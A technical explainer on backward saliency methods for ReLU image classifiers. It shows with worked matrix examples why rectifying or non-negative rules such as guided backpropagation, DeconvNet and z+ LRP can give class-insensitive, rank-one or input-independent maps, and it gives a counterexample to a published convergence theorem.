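# Why saliency methods with non-negative or signal-direction backward rules can give rank-one or input-independent maps

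## How a saliency map is computed backward through a ReLU network

A saliency map is an array that scores each element of an input for its part in a neural network's output. For an image classifier, the elements are pixels, and people usually view the map as a heat map next to the photograph. If the network labels a photograph "cat", the bright pixels are supposed to be the ones that led to that label, so a user can check whether it depends on the cat or on the sofa behind it.

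One way to compute a saliency map is to cover patches of the image one at a time and measure how far the score falls, which requires running the network again for every patch. Backward methods need much less computation because they start with a score at one output and propagate it down through the layers to the pixels in a single pass. A backward rule specifies how to compute the scores at each layer from those at the layer above. The gradient is one such rule, and most other methods are modifications of it.

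### The network and its gradient

A ReLU network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below, multiplies it by a matrix of weights and replaces every negative result with zero:

$$h_l = \max(0,\; W_l h_{l-1}), \qquad l = 1, \dots, n$$

Here $h_0 = x$ is the input, $h_l$ holds the activations of layer $l$, and $W_l$ is its weight matrix, with one row per neuron. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function $\max(0, \cdot)$. The output $h_n = f(x)$ holds one score per class. Most classifiers don't apply ReLU to the last layer, so scores can be negative. Biases can be written as weights on an extra neuron whose value is always 1. Convolution, the main operation in image networks, also fits this notation because it is multiplication by a very sparse matrix. "Later" layers are those nearer the output.

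*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the gradient map for deep image classifiers. It starts from a linear classifier with score $w^T x + b$, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image it is approximately a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. The map takes the absolute value of each derivative and, for colour images, keeps the largest value across the three channels at each pixel. A high value marks a pixel where a small change would move the class score a lot.

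In a ReLU network this gradient has a simple form. Nudge $h_{l-1}$ by a small vector $\delta$. The weighted sums in layer $l$ change by $W_l \delta$. A neuron with a positive activation passes its share of the change on at full size, and a neuron stuck at zero passes on nothing. Let $M_l$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one, so that the change in $h_l$ is $M_l W_l \delta$. Chain the layers together, transpose (because the sweep goes from output to input), and the gradient of output $k$ is

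$$\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x} = W_1^T M_1 \, W_2^T M_2 \cdots W_n^T M_n \, v_k$$

where $v_k$ has a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. If the last layer has no ReLU, $M_n$ is just the identity.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The vector $v_k$ selects an output. Then $W_n^T$ distributes that output's score to the neurons of layer $n-1$ in proportion to the weights, and $M_{n-1}$ sets the values at inactive neurons to zero. These two steps repeat down through the layers. The value at a neuron at any stage of such a backward pass is its relevance. For the gradient, this is the derivative of the chosen output with respect to that neuron.

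In this product, the choice of output affects only the rightmost factor, $v_k$, and the input affects only the masks. Two images that activate exactly the same neurons therefore have the same gradient.

### Two operations that share a name

The forward mask $M_l$ records which neurons were active when the network ran on this input, and it is part of the true derivative. "Applying the ReLU in the backward pass" can mean multiplying by this mask, but it can also mean backward rectification, which sets negative relevance to zero at each layer on the way down. The gradient never does this, because a negative derivative correctly shows that raising a neuron's activation would lower the score.

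Backward rectification goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), which introduced DeconvNet to project a neuron's activation back to the pixels that caused it. DeconvNet runs the network's operations in reverse and applies a ReLU to the backward signal at every layer. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that because a ReLU network's activations are never negative, a valid reconstruction of them should not be negative either. Simonyan and colleagues found that DeconvNet matches the gradient at convolution and pooling and differs only at the ReLU, where the gradient zeroes the backward signal if the forward input was negative, while DeconvNet zeroes it if the backward signal itself is negative.

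*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which passes a value back through a ReLU only if both the ReLU's forward input and the value itself are positive. This was meant to stop the flow through neurons that decrease the activation under study, and it did produce cleaner images. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that neither guided backpropagation nor DeconvNet computes a true gradient. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) adds that both methods can fail to highlight inputs that lower the output.

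### A network small enough to do by hand

Take two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, with no biases and no ReLU on the outputs:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (1, 2), the hidden activations are (5, 1) and the outputs are 9 and 2. The backward pass for output 1 starts with $v_1 = (1, 0)$. Multiplying by $W_2^T$ puts relevance (2, −1) on the hidden neurons. Both neurons are active, so the forward mask removes nothing, and multiplying by $W_1^T$ gives 2·(1, 2) − 1·(3, −1) = (−1, 5). These are the correct coefficients, because output 1 equals $-x_1 + 5x_2$ whenever both hidden neurons are active. The same steps for output 2 give (1, −3) on the hidden layer and (−8, 5) on the input. The second input therefore matters more for output 1, and the first matters more for output 2.

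If we now set the negative values at the hidden layer to zero, (2, −1) becomes (2, 0) for output 1, and the map is (2, 4). For output 2, (1, −3) becomes (1, 0) and the map is (1, 2). Both maps point in the same direction. They also give the first input a positive score, although raising that input lowers both outputs.

Two further inputs separate the rules. At (1, 4) the second hidden neuron is off, and at (3, −2) the first one is.

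| Input | Output explained | Gradient | Guided backpropagation | DeconvNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (−1, 5) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
| (1, 2) | 2 | (−8, 5) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| (1, 4) | 1 | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
| (1, 4) | 2 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| (3, −2) | 1 | (−3, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 4) |
| (3, −2) | 2 | (−9, 3) | (0, 0) | (1, 2) |

At (1, 4), the gradient maps for the two outputs have a common direction because only one hidden neuron is active and both outputs are multiples of it, so they depend on the input in the same way. At (1, 2), guided backpropagation yields the same numbers even though the network behaves differently there, because the common direction comes from rectifying the backward signal rather than from the forward mask.

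The DeconvNet column has the same direction in every row because, without the forward mask, the rule doesn't depend on the input. Real DeconvNets still depend on the input because they also use the recorded positions of the maxima in the pooling layers, which differ from image to image.

This result depends on the signs in $W_2$. If its second row were (−1, 6), the rectified map for output 2 at (1, 2) would be (18, −6), which points in a very different direction from (2, 4). So rectification in a single layer can erase the difference between two outputs, but it does not always.

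### Rank one, and what normalising hides

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent columns it has. At the input (1, 2), multiplying the gradient chain from outputs to inputs gives a matrix with columns (−1, 5) and (−8, 5). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is two, and different starting vectors can produce results that point in different directions. At (1, 4), the columns are (2, 4) and (1, 2). The first is twice the second, so the rank is one.

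Any rank-one matrix is the outer product of two vectors, $C = c\,\gamma^T$: each column is the vector $c$ times one of the entries of $\gamma$. In the example $c = (1, 2)$ and $\gamma = (2, 1)$. Multiply such a matrix by any vector $v$ and

$$C v = c\,(\gamma^T v)$$

The bracket is a single number. Whatever $v$ was, the result is a multiple of $c$ (or zero, if the bracket vanishes).

Suppose a method's backward matrices for the first few layers multiply out to $c\,\gamma^T$. Everything from the later layers, including the last weight matrix and the vector $v_k$ that selects the class, stands to the right of that product and can only change the number that multiplies $c$. The saliency map would still be a multiple of $c$ if one replaced the later weights in this backward product with noise or explained a different class. The vector $c$ itself may well vary from image to image, so a rank-one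 map can look quite different for different photographs.

This effect can matter even when a product of finitely many matrices is not exactly rank one. If the product's columns are nearly parallel, the later layers can still change the map's direction slightly, but perhaps too little to see.

The multiple carries some information, but the displayed map rarely shows it. Raw relevance values have no natural unit, so software rescales each map before displaying it. For instance, *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) divides each back-projected map by twice its largest absolute value and adds one half, which puts zero at mid-grey. Under that formula, the rectified maps (2, 4) and (1, 2) both become (0.75, 1), so they look identical. The true gradients (−1, 5) and (−8, 5) become (0.4, 1) and (0, 0.81), which look different. A negative multiple would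 still show as a picture with light and dark reversed, unless the method takes absolute values first.

Backward rectification is not linear, so matrix rank does not apply to it. In the small network at (1, 2), starting guided backpropagation from (−1, 0) instead of (1, 0) gives a hidden relevance of (−2, 1). Rectification changes this to (0, 1), and the resulting saliency map is (3, −1). A rank-one matrix would return a multiple of (1, 2). Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet can therefore give two classes the same map without any rank-one matrix, so they need a separate analysis.

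### The methods, and a puzzle

Apart from the gradient, all of the following are modified backpropagation: their backward rule departs from the derivative.

- The gradient uses the transposed weights and the forward mask.
- DeconvNet swaps the forward mask for backward rectification.
- Guided backpropagation applies both.
- The z⁺ family shares each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions only. It includes one setting of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the scheme of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*; Deep Taylor Decomposition, for layers whose inputs are non-negative; and Excitation Backprop, from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*.
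- PatternNet and PatternAttribution, both from Kindermans and colleagues, keep the gradient's procedure but replace each neuron's weights, the first with an estimated signal direction (the direction in which the neuron's inputs vary together with its output), the second with the elementwise product of weights and direction.
- DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, passes down differences from a reference input instead of derivatives, and can keep positive and negative contributions apart.

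LRP, as Bach and colleagues defined it, is broader than the z⁺ rule. It requires total relevance to stay the same from layer to layer, and many rules satisfy that. They also intended negative relevance to represent evidence against the class, which the z⁺ rule does not preserve. Another version of LRP, the z-rule, keeps the negative contributions. In plain ReLU networks it equals the gradient times the input, so it behaves like a gradient method.

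Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested these modified methods and RectGrad, a relative of guided backpropagation, on standard image classifiers. They reported that all of them except DeepLIFT ignore the parameters of the later layers, though an LRP variant that lets more negative relevance through was less affected on one network. In one demonstration, they used the z⁺ setting of LRP on the 16-layer classifier VGG-16 to explain "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same photograph. After rescaling, the summed absolute difference between the two maps was 0.000371.

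An explanation of a class score should depend on the last layer. In a ReLU classifier, all classes share the layers below it, so the cat score and the dog score differ only in how the last layer weights the same neurons. A map that ignores the last layer cannot reflect that difference. Practitioners had meanwhile used such maps; Sixt and colleagues cite a study that used the z⁺ setting of LRP to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

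It is also odd that such different changes to the backward rule can all give rank-one or input-independent maps. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet discard negative relevance, and the z⁺ rule produces none when the starting relevance is positive. But PatternNet can produce negative relevance and keeps it, and Kindermans and colleagues considered it an advantage that their method needs no additional rectifiers.

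## Four things a saliency map can fail to depend on

A backward method takes an input $x$, the output $k$ to explain and the network's weights $\theta$. $R(x, k, \theta)$ denotes the direction of the map it returns, where two maps that differ only in scale or sign have the same direction. A good explanation should usually change when any of the three changes. A map can fail to depend on one of them and still depend strongly on the others, so insensitivity to the output and insensitivity to the weights are separate problems that can have separate causes.

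This gives four possible failures:

- A map is class-insensitive if $R(x, k, \theta) = R(x, j, \theta)$ for any two outputs $k$ and $j$.
- It is insensitive to the later weights if there is a layer $l$ such that replacing all the weights above $l$ leaves $R$ unchanged.
- It is insensitive to all weights if $R(x, k, \theta) = R(x, k, \theta')$ for any two sets of weights.
- It is input-independent if $R(x, k, \theta) = R(x', k, \theta)$ for any two inputs.

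Most real methods satisfy these equations only approximately. It can also be correct for a map not to depend on something. For example, the gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector for every image, because a given change to a pixel has the same effect on the score whatever the rest of the image looks like. The equations describe a failure only when the network's behaviour varies but the map stays the same.

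### Which failures bring others with them

A map that ignores all weights obviously ignores the later ones. Less obviously, a map that ignores the last layer's weights must also be class-insensitive. Swap rows $k$ and $j$ of the last weight matrix, and call the new set of weights $\theta'$. The two scores trade places, so explaining output $k$ of the new network is the same task as explaining output $j$ of the old one, and $R(x, k, \theta') = R(x, j, \theta)$. But a map that ignores the last layer can't have changed in the swap, so $R(x, k, \theta') = R(x, k, \theta)$ as well. Outputs $k$ and $j$ therefore get the same map. (This assumes that the method tells outputs apart only by their weights, as all the backward methods above do.)

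The converse is false. A method that ignores the user's choice of $k$ and always returns the gradient of the sum of all class scores is class-insensitive, but its map still depends on the last layer's weights.

Input-independence neither implies any of the other failures nor follows from them. An edge detector's output doesn't depend on the class or the weights, but it differs from image to image. In the variant of the small network from the previous section that has (−1, 6) as the second row of $W_2$, DeconvNet's maps depend on both layers' weights and point in different directions for the two classes, but each map is the same at every input.

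### What rank-one convergence implies

When the backward matrices of the first $l$ layers multiply out to $c\,\gamma^T$, the map is always a multiple of $c$, so apart from its scale it does not depend on the class or the later weights. This holds even if the later weights are replaced in the network itself, and not just in the backward product, because the activations and masks in the earlier layers do not depend on them.

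The vector $c$, on the other hand, depends on the weights of the first $l$ layers, and for most rules it also depends on the image. Under the z⁺ rule, as Sixt and colleagues write it, the fraction of neuron $j$'s relevance that goes to its input $i$ is

$$\frac{\max(0,\; w_{ji} h_i)}{\sum_m \max(0,\; w_{jm} h_m)}$$

where the $h$ values are activations from the forward pass. The rule applies no separate ReLU mask, but it doesn't need one: an inactive neuron has $h_i = 0$, so it receives nothing.

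The simplest network with an exactly rank-one map has a single neuron in its first hidden layer and any number of layers above it. Suppose that neuron has weights (1, 2). At the input (1, 2), the two contributions are 1 and 4, so the z⁺ map is a multiple of (0.2, 0.8). At (3, 1), the contributions are 3 and 2, so the map is a multiple of (0.6, 0.4). Changing the neuron's weights to (3, 1) would turn the first map into a multiple of (0.6, 0.4) as well. The map's direction therefore depends on the image and the early weights, but not on the class or anything above the neuron. Class-insensitivity is correct in this network because every output depends on the input through one neuron. A long z⁺ chain is a problem because it can produce nearly the same structure in a network without such a bottleneck.

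Rank-one convergence alone therefore does not imply that a map is independent of all the weights or of the input, though it may be independent of either for some other reason. If the backward matrices are the same for every image, $c$ is too, so PatternNet, whose pattern matrices are fixed, needs to be examined separately. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) report in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that several modified methods, including the z⁺ rule, produce maps that resemble the input even when the network's weights are random, a result that rank-one convergence does not predict.

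### Four crude maps

It helps to try the definitions on maps whose construction is completely known.

An edge detector uses only the image, so its map changes with every image but does not depend on the class or any of the network's weights. Adebayo and colleagues, as Zheng and colleagues recount, pointed out that its output can look much like a saliency map. A map that equals the input fails to depend on the same things, so the four definitions cannot distinguish it from an edge detector's map.

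A fixed template, the same picture for every image, has all four failures.

The last case is a heatmap that sums the activations at each position in the last convolutional layer and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. This map depends on the image and on the weights up to that layer, but it does not depend on the weights above or on which output the user wants to explain. A rank-one chain has the same failures, although the heatmap involves no backward pass.

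| Map | Explained output | Later weights | All weights | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | depends | depends | depends | depends |
| Edge detector | ignores | ignores | ignores | depends |
| Map equal to the input | ignores | ignores | ignores | depends |
| Fixed template | ignores | ignores | ignores | ignores |
| Last-layer activations | ignores | ignores | depends (early ones) | depends |
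| Rank-one chain under the z⁺ rule | ignores | ignores | depends (early ones) | depends |
| DeconvNet without max-pooling | depends | depends | depends | ignores |

"Depends" here means that the map can change in general, even if it stays the same for some networks, including some of the small examples above.

A single map can't reveal any of these failures, because each is defined by comparing at least two maps. For example, a method could use the gradient map for one photograph as a fixed template, returning it for every image, class and network. This method and the gradient method give identical maps for that photograph, but the template method has all four failures and the gradient method has none.

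Maps from real saliency methods can also look alike when only one depends on the input. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, computed maps for a photograph of a tabby cat using a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and no pooling. The gradient and DeconvNet maps both looked like noise. But the gradient noise depends on the photograph, because the forward masks do, while their formula for the DeconvNet noise doesn't contain the input.

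A fixed template can also do reasonably well on a benchmark. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) used saliency maps for 4,276 photographs as first guesses for GrabCut, an algorithm that separates a foreground object from its background. As a baseline, they gave GrabCut the same Gaussian blob for every photograph.

| First guess | Overlap with the true object (intersection over union) | Pixels labelled correctly |
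|---|---|---|
| Fixed Gaussian blob | 46.3% | 79.0% |
| DeconvNet (AlexNet) | 48.3% | 75.9% |
| DeconvNet (VGG-16) | 48.2% | 76.5% |
| Gradient (AlexNet) | 57.1% | 82.8% |

The blob roughly tied with DeconvNet, partly because GrabCut greatly improved even this weak starting point, and probably also because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle.

### DeconvNet without max-pooling

The fixed template is an artificial example, but a published method also becomes input-independent on some networks. The explanation depends on where a backward pass gets its information about the image.

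Mahendran and Vedaldi worked out what the backward step through each type of layer uses from the forward pass. The step through a linear or convolutional layer uses nothing from it, only the transposed weights. The gradient step through a ReLU layer uses the forward mask, and the step through a max-pooling layer uses the pooling switches, which record the position of the maximum in each small window. Apart from the starting vector, information specific to the image can enter only through the masks or the switches.

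DeconvNet drops the masks and rectifies the backward signal instead. In a network without max-pooling there are no switches either. Writing $\rho$ for the function that sets negative values to zero, the map for output $k$ is

$$W_1^T \, \rho\Big(W_2^T \, \rho\big(\cdots \rho(W_n^T v_k)\big)\Big)$$

and $x$ does not appear anywhere. Zeiler and Fergus start from the neuron's activation instead of from 1, which does bring in one number from the image, but a positive starting value only rescales the map. A given class therefore gets the same map for every image. This is easy to miss, because people usually explain whichever class scores highest. A photograph of a cat and one of a truck would get different maps, and only a comparison of two cats would expose the problem.

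*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) also concludes that, without pooling layers, DeconvNet shows average salient features and does not explain individual images.

Springenberg and colleagues encountered this with a classifier built entirely from convolutions, which shrinks the image by moving its filters in steps of two pixels instead of pooling. They noted that DeconvNet could then run without being tied to any image, and they used it to make one picture per filter, which is a reasonable way to see what a filter has learned. The method worked for the first three layers but failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure in higher ones. Their explanation is that a neuron high in the network responds to many different patterns, so no single picture can represent them all, and a reasonable reconstruction has to draw on a particular image.

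### What the pooling switches carry

Suppose a 2×2 window holds the activations 1, 7, 3 and 2. Max-pooling passes 7 upward and records its position, called a switch. On the way back, a relevance of 5 goes entirely to that position, and the other three positions get zero. If the maximum is in a different corner of the window for another photograph, the same 5 goes there instead. Switches record only where the maximum was, not how strong it was, but there are many of them. The first pooling layer of VGG-16 alone has 112 × 112 × 64, or about 800,000. Zeiler and Fergus credited the switches with making a DeconvNet reconstruction resemble a piece of the original photograph.

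Mahendran and Vedaldi measured how much the switches reveal by training separate networks to reconstruct an image from a classifier's output plus the switches, the ReLU masks, or both. The squared-distance error was 36% lower with the switches than with the masks, and using both lowered it by a further 15%. So the switches contain more information about the image than the masks do, and much of the information in the masks is already in the switches.

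An earlier comparison supports this. *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013) shows that deconvolutional reconstructions contain many of the image's edges when the network uses max-pooling, but have no discernible structure when it uses average pooling, which has no maximum to record. The reconstructions started from whole feature maps of the top layer, which contain some information about the image, but without switches this evidently wasn't enough to produce a recognisable picture.

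Springenberg and colleagues also tested the switches directly. After training their network, they replaced the two-pixel steps with 2×2 max-pooling, which gave them switches to record. Without the switches, DeconvNet failed completely, while guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without them. That fits the account above, because guided backpropagation also gets information about the image from the forward masks. The comparison is imperfect because the network had never trained with pooling, which Springenberg and colleagues suggest as one possible reason for DeconvNet's weak results.

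The switches can partly replace the missing masks. Nie and colleagues point out that the largest activation in a window is usually positive, so relevance that follows the switches mostly reaches active neurons, where the mask would have let it through. With max-pooling, DeconvNet therefore behaves much like guided backpropagation and also tends to recover the input.

Making a saliency map depend on the image does not make it depend on the class. Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the masks and switches from one photograph fixed and changed only the neuron under study in AlexNet. They compared maps for the most active neuron, a randomly chosen neuron and a random positive mixture of all the neurons. The maps barely differed, particularly for the deepest layers.

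Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the gradient map also changes little between classes, which seems to conflict with Nie and colleagues, who saw it change greatly for VGG-16. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the maps by eye. Nie and colleagues also measured the average distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes over 10,000 photographs, and it was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. Perhaps the gradient highlights the same region for every class, but the individual pixels within that region differ. A computed distance would register such differences, while someone comparing the maps by eye might miss them, but neither comparison tests this explanation.

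Gu, Yang and Tresp had attributed class-insensitivity to missing ReLU masks and pooling switches. Sixt and colleagues reject that explanation, and the z⁺ rule supports their view. Its formula multiplies by the activations, which are zero wherever the ReLU mask would be zero, yet the rule is still class-insensitive.

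## Why chains of non-negative matrices approach rank one

The z⁺ rule shares a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. As a matrix, the step from layer $l$ down to layer $l-1$ is

$$r_{l-1} = Z_l\, r_l, \qquad (Z_l)_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\; w_{ji} h_i)}{\sum_m \max(0,\; w_{jm} h_m)}$$

where $r_l$ holds the relevance of layer $l$ and the $h$ values are the activations of layer $l-1$. Column $j$ of $Z_l$ lists the shares of neuron $j$'s relevance that go to each neuron below it. The saliency map for output $k$ is $Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n$ times a starting vector with the score $f_k(x)$ in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere.

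LRP reduces to the z⁺ rule when α = 1 and β = 0, which gives positive contributions full weight and negative ones none. Deep Taylor Decomposition has two other rules for inputs that can be negative or have fixed bounds, such as pixels, but Sixt and colleagues note that these were also designed to be non-negative.

In the small network from the first section, at the input (1, 2), the first hidden neuron receives contributions of 1 and 4 and the second receives 3 and −2, so the columns of $Z_1$ are (0.2, 0.8) and (1, 0). Output 1 receives 10 and −1 from the hidden neurons, and output 2 receives 5 and −3. Both columns of $Z_2$ are therefore (1, 0), and both outputs get a map in the direction (0.2, 0.8). The second hidden neuron lowers output 2 more than output 1, but the rule discards this difference.

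If the second row of $W_2$ is (−1, 6) instead, only the second hidden neuron contributes positively to output 2. The columns of $Z_2$ are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the maps point in the directions (0.2, 0.8) and (1, 0). So non-negative entries alone don't give every output the same map. The columns also have to overlap, and in a deep network a partial overlap in each layer can be enough.

### The shrinking cone

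The argument of Sixt and colleagues rests on three premises:

1. Every backward matrix $Z_l$ has only non-negative entries.
2. The map is the product of these matrices times a starting vector.
3. In each layer, any two columns overlap, meaning that at least one input contributes positively to both neurons.

Let $P_l$ be the product of the matrices of the first $l$ layers. Adding another layer gives $P_l Z_{l+1}$, and each column of this product is a sum of the columns of $P_l$ with non-negative weights. All such sums form a cone with its tip at zero, so the new columns lie inside the old cone, and adding more layers can't widen it.

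Overlap between columns of $Z_{l+1}$ should narrow the cone spanned by the product's columns. If two columns of $Z_{l+1}$ have positive entries in the same row, the corresponding columns of the new product both include a multiple of the same column of the previous product, which pulls their directions together. If this continues until the cone has shrunk to a single ray, all the columns point the same way and the product has rank one.

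The layers nearest the pixels set the original cone, and the layers above them and the choice of class only pick a direction inside the part that remains. The gradient is not restricted to this cone because its matrices contain negative weights. In the small network, the gradient map for output 1 was 2·(1, 2) − 1·(3, −1) = (−1, 5), which lies outside the cone spanned by (1, 2) and (3, −1) because of the subtraction.

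For a numerical example, suppose every layer has the same backward matrix $B$, with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). Start one backward pass from (1, 0) and another from (0, 1). The results after $n$ layers are the two columns of $B^n$:

| Layers | Started from (1, 0) | Started from (0, 1) | Half the L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) | 0.09 |
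| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 6 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.571, 0.429) | 0.0007 |

The two starting vectors differ by (1, −1), and multiplying (1, −1) by $B$ gives (0.3, −0.3). Each layer therefore reduces the L1 distance between the vectors (the sum of the absolute differences between their entries) to 30% of its previous value, so $0.3^n$ of it remains after $n$ layers. Both passes approach (4/7, 3/7), the vector with total 1 that $B$ leaves unchanged. After six layers, corresponding entries differ by less than 0.001, which is smaller than one grey level in an 8-bit image (about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1).

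### Theorem 1 and its forerunners

Mathematicians knew of this effect long before saliency maps existed. *Contractive inhomogeneous products of non-negative matrices* (1979) recounts Hajnal's earlier result that products of square non-negative matrices approach positive matrices of rank one "under wide conditions". The 1979 paper also shows that, for matrices from what it calls an ergodic set, the distance between the directions that come from two positive starting vectors falls at least exponentially as more matrices are applied. An important condition on such a set is that, for some fixed number $g$, every product of $g$ of its matrices has only positive entries.

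Sixt and colleagues cite Hajnal's 1976 paper and Friedland's *Convergence of products of matrices in projective spaces* (2006) for similar results on square matrices. Network layers usually differ in size, so they wanted a version that also covers rectangular matrices. They state in Theorem 1 that if a sequence of non-negative matrices $A_1, A_2, \dots$ has a limit with no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns, the product $A_1 A_2 A_3 \cdots$ converges to a rank-one matrix.

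Two non-negative columns are orthogonal exactly when no row has a positive entry in both, so the second exclusion is equivalent to the overlap premise.

"Converges" must refer to the directions of the columns, because the product itself may not converge. When the 2×2 matrix of ones is repeatedly multiplied by itself, the entries double each time and grow without bound, although the columns always point in the same direction. Rescaling the whole product doesn't generally make it converge either. Olivier and Thomas (2009), in *Projective Convergence of Columns for Inhomogeneous Products of Matrices with Nonnegative Entries*, observe that the rescaled product diverges in a wide range of situations, so they study the rescaled columns one by one.

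The proof of Theorem 1 does track directions, using $s_n$, the cosine of the largest angle between any two columns of the product after $n$ matrices. By the cone argument $s_n$ never falls, and a cosine can't exceed 1, so $s_n$ converges. The rest of the proof is an attempted contradiction. If the limit were below 1, each new matrix would multiply $s_n$ by a factor that exceeds 1 by a fixed amount, which would eventually push $s_n$ past 1. According to the proof, this argument fails only for sequences that the theorem excludes.

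### A sequence that keeps rank two

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that the theorem is false as stated. Let every matrix in the sequence be

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The sequence is constant, so it has a limit. No column of $A$ is zero, and no two are orthogonal because all three have a 1 in the top row. The first column of $A^n$ is (1, 0, 0), and the other two are $(2^n - 1,\, 2^n,\, 0)$ and $(2^n - 1,\, 0,\, 2^n)$.

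| Matrices multiplied | Second column | Third column | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 0, 2) | 0.20 |
| 2 | (3, 4, 0) | (3, 0, 4) | 0.36 |
| 3 | (7, 8, 0) | (7, 0, 8) | 0.43 |
| 10 | (1023, 1024, 0) | (1023, 0, 1024) | 0.4995 |

The cone narrows at every step, but its angle approaches 60 degrees (a cosine of 0.5) rather than zero. Dividing the product by $2^n$ gives a limit with columns (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which has rank two.

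The error in the proof is in how it rescales the columns. Each new second column is the old first column plus twice the old second column. The first column always has length 1, while the old second column has length roughly $1.4 \cdot 2^n$. The proof divides each column by its length, which doesn't change the angle between them. But to get the same new column from the rescaled ones, it would also have to multiply the weights 1 and 2 by the corresponding lengths. It leaves them unchanged, as if the first column still made up a third of the mixture, when its real share roughly halves with every matrix. The first column is all that the second and third columns have in common, so each step brings them closer by less than the step before, and the steps add up to a finite amount.

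$s_n$ still never falls, because this holds for any non-negative mixing weights, but it is no longer guaranteed to keep rising by at least a fixed factor.

The last lines of the proof also rule out columns with a single non-zero entry, such as the first column of $A$, but the theorem's statement does not. Adding this condition to the theorem would still not make it true. The 4×4 matrix with columns (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 3) has no such column, no zero column and no orthogonal pair of columns. As $n$ grows, its $n$th power divided by $3^n$ approaches a matrix whose last two columns are (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 1) and whose other columns are zero, so the rank is again two.

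Both examples are square, so any correct theorem that products of square matrices approach rank one must include a condition that these examples violate. For powers of a single matrix, the condition concerns eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches the vectors whose direction it preserves. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Perron-Frobenius theorem*, the largest eigenvalue of a non-negative matrix is simple, with a positive eigenvector, if no proper subset of the coordinates forms a closed system. $A$ violates this condition because it maps (1, 0, 0) to itself. Its largest eigenvalue, 2, has two independent eigenvectors, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and both remain in the limit.

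### What conservation adds

Under the z⁺ rule without biases, each column of $Z_l$ sums to one because it consists of the shares of one neuron's relevance. Total relevance is therefore the same in every layer. Theorem 1 doesn't use this property, which is called conservation. The columns of $A$, by contrast, sum to 1, 3 and 3, which allows two of them to outgrow the other.

Dividing each column of $A$ by its sum gives (1, 0, 0), (1/3, 2/3, 0) and (1/3, 0, 2/3), with zeros in the same places as before. But the second column of the $n$th power is now $(1 - (2/3)^n,\, (2/3)^n,\, 0)$ and the third is $(1 - (2/3)^n,\, 0,\, (2/3)^n)$, so all three columns approach (1, 0, 0). With conservation, the same pattern of overlap is enough for the powers to approach rank one.

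This works in general. Take a matrix $Z$ with non-negative entries and columns that sum to one, and define its contraction coefficient as half the largest L1 distance between any two columns $z_j$ and $z_k$:

$$\tau(Z) = \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{j,k} \lVert z_j - z_k \rVert_1$$

Let $v$ and $v'$ be two relevance vectors with the same total. Their difference $d$ has entries that sum to zero, so its positive entries and its negative entries have the same total size $t$, which is half of $\lVert d \rVert_1$. Multiplying by $Z$ turns the positive part into $t$ times an average of the columns of $Z$ and the negative part into $t$ times another average of them. Two averages of the same columns can't be farther apart than the two most distant columns, and those are $2\tau(Z)$ apart. Therefore

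$$\lVert Z v - Z v' \rVert_1 \;\le\; \tau(Z)\, \lVert v - v' \rVert_1$$

and over $n$ layers the fraction of the difference that survives is at most $\tau(Z_1)\,\tau(Z_2) \cdots \tau(Z_n)$.

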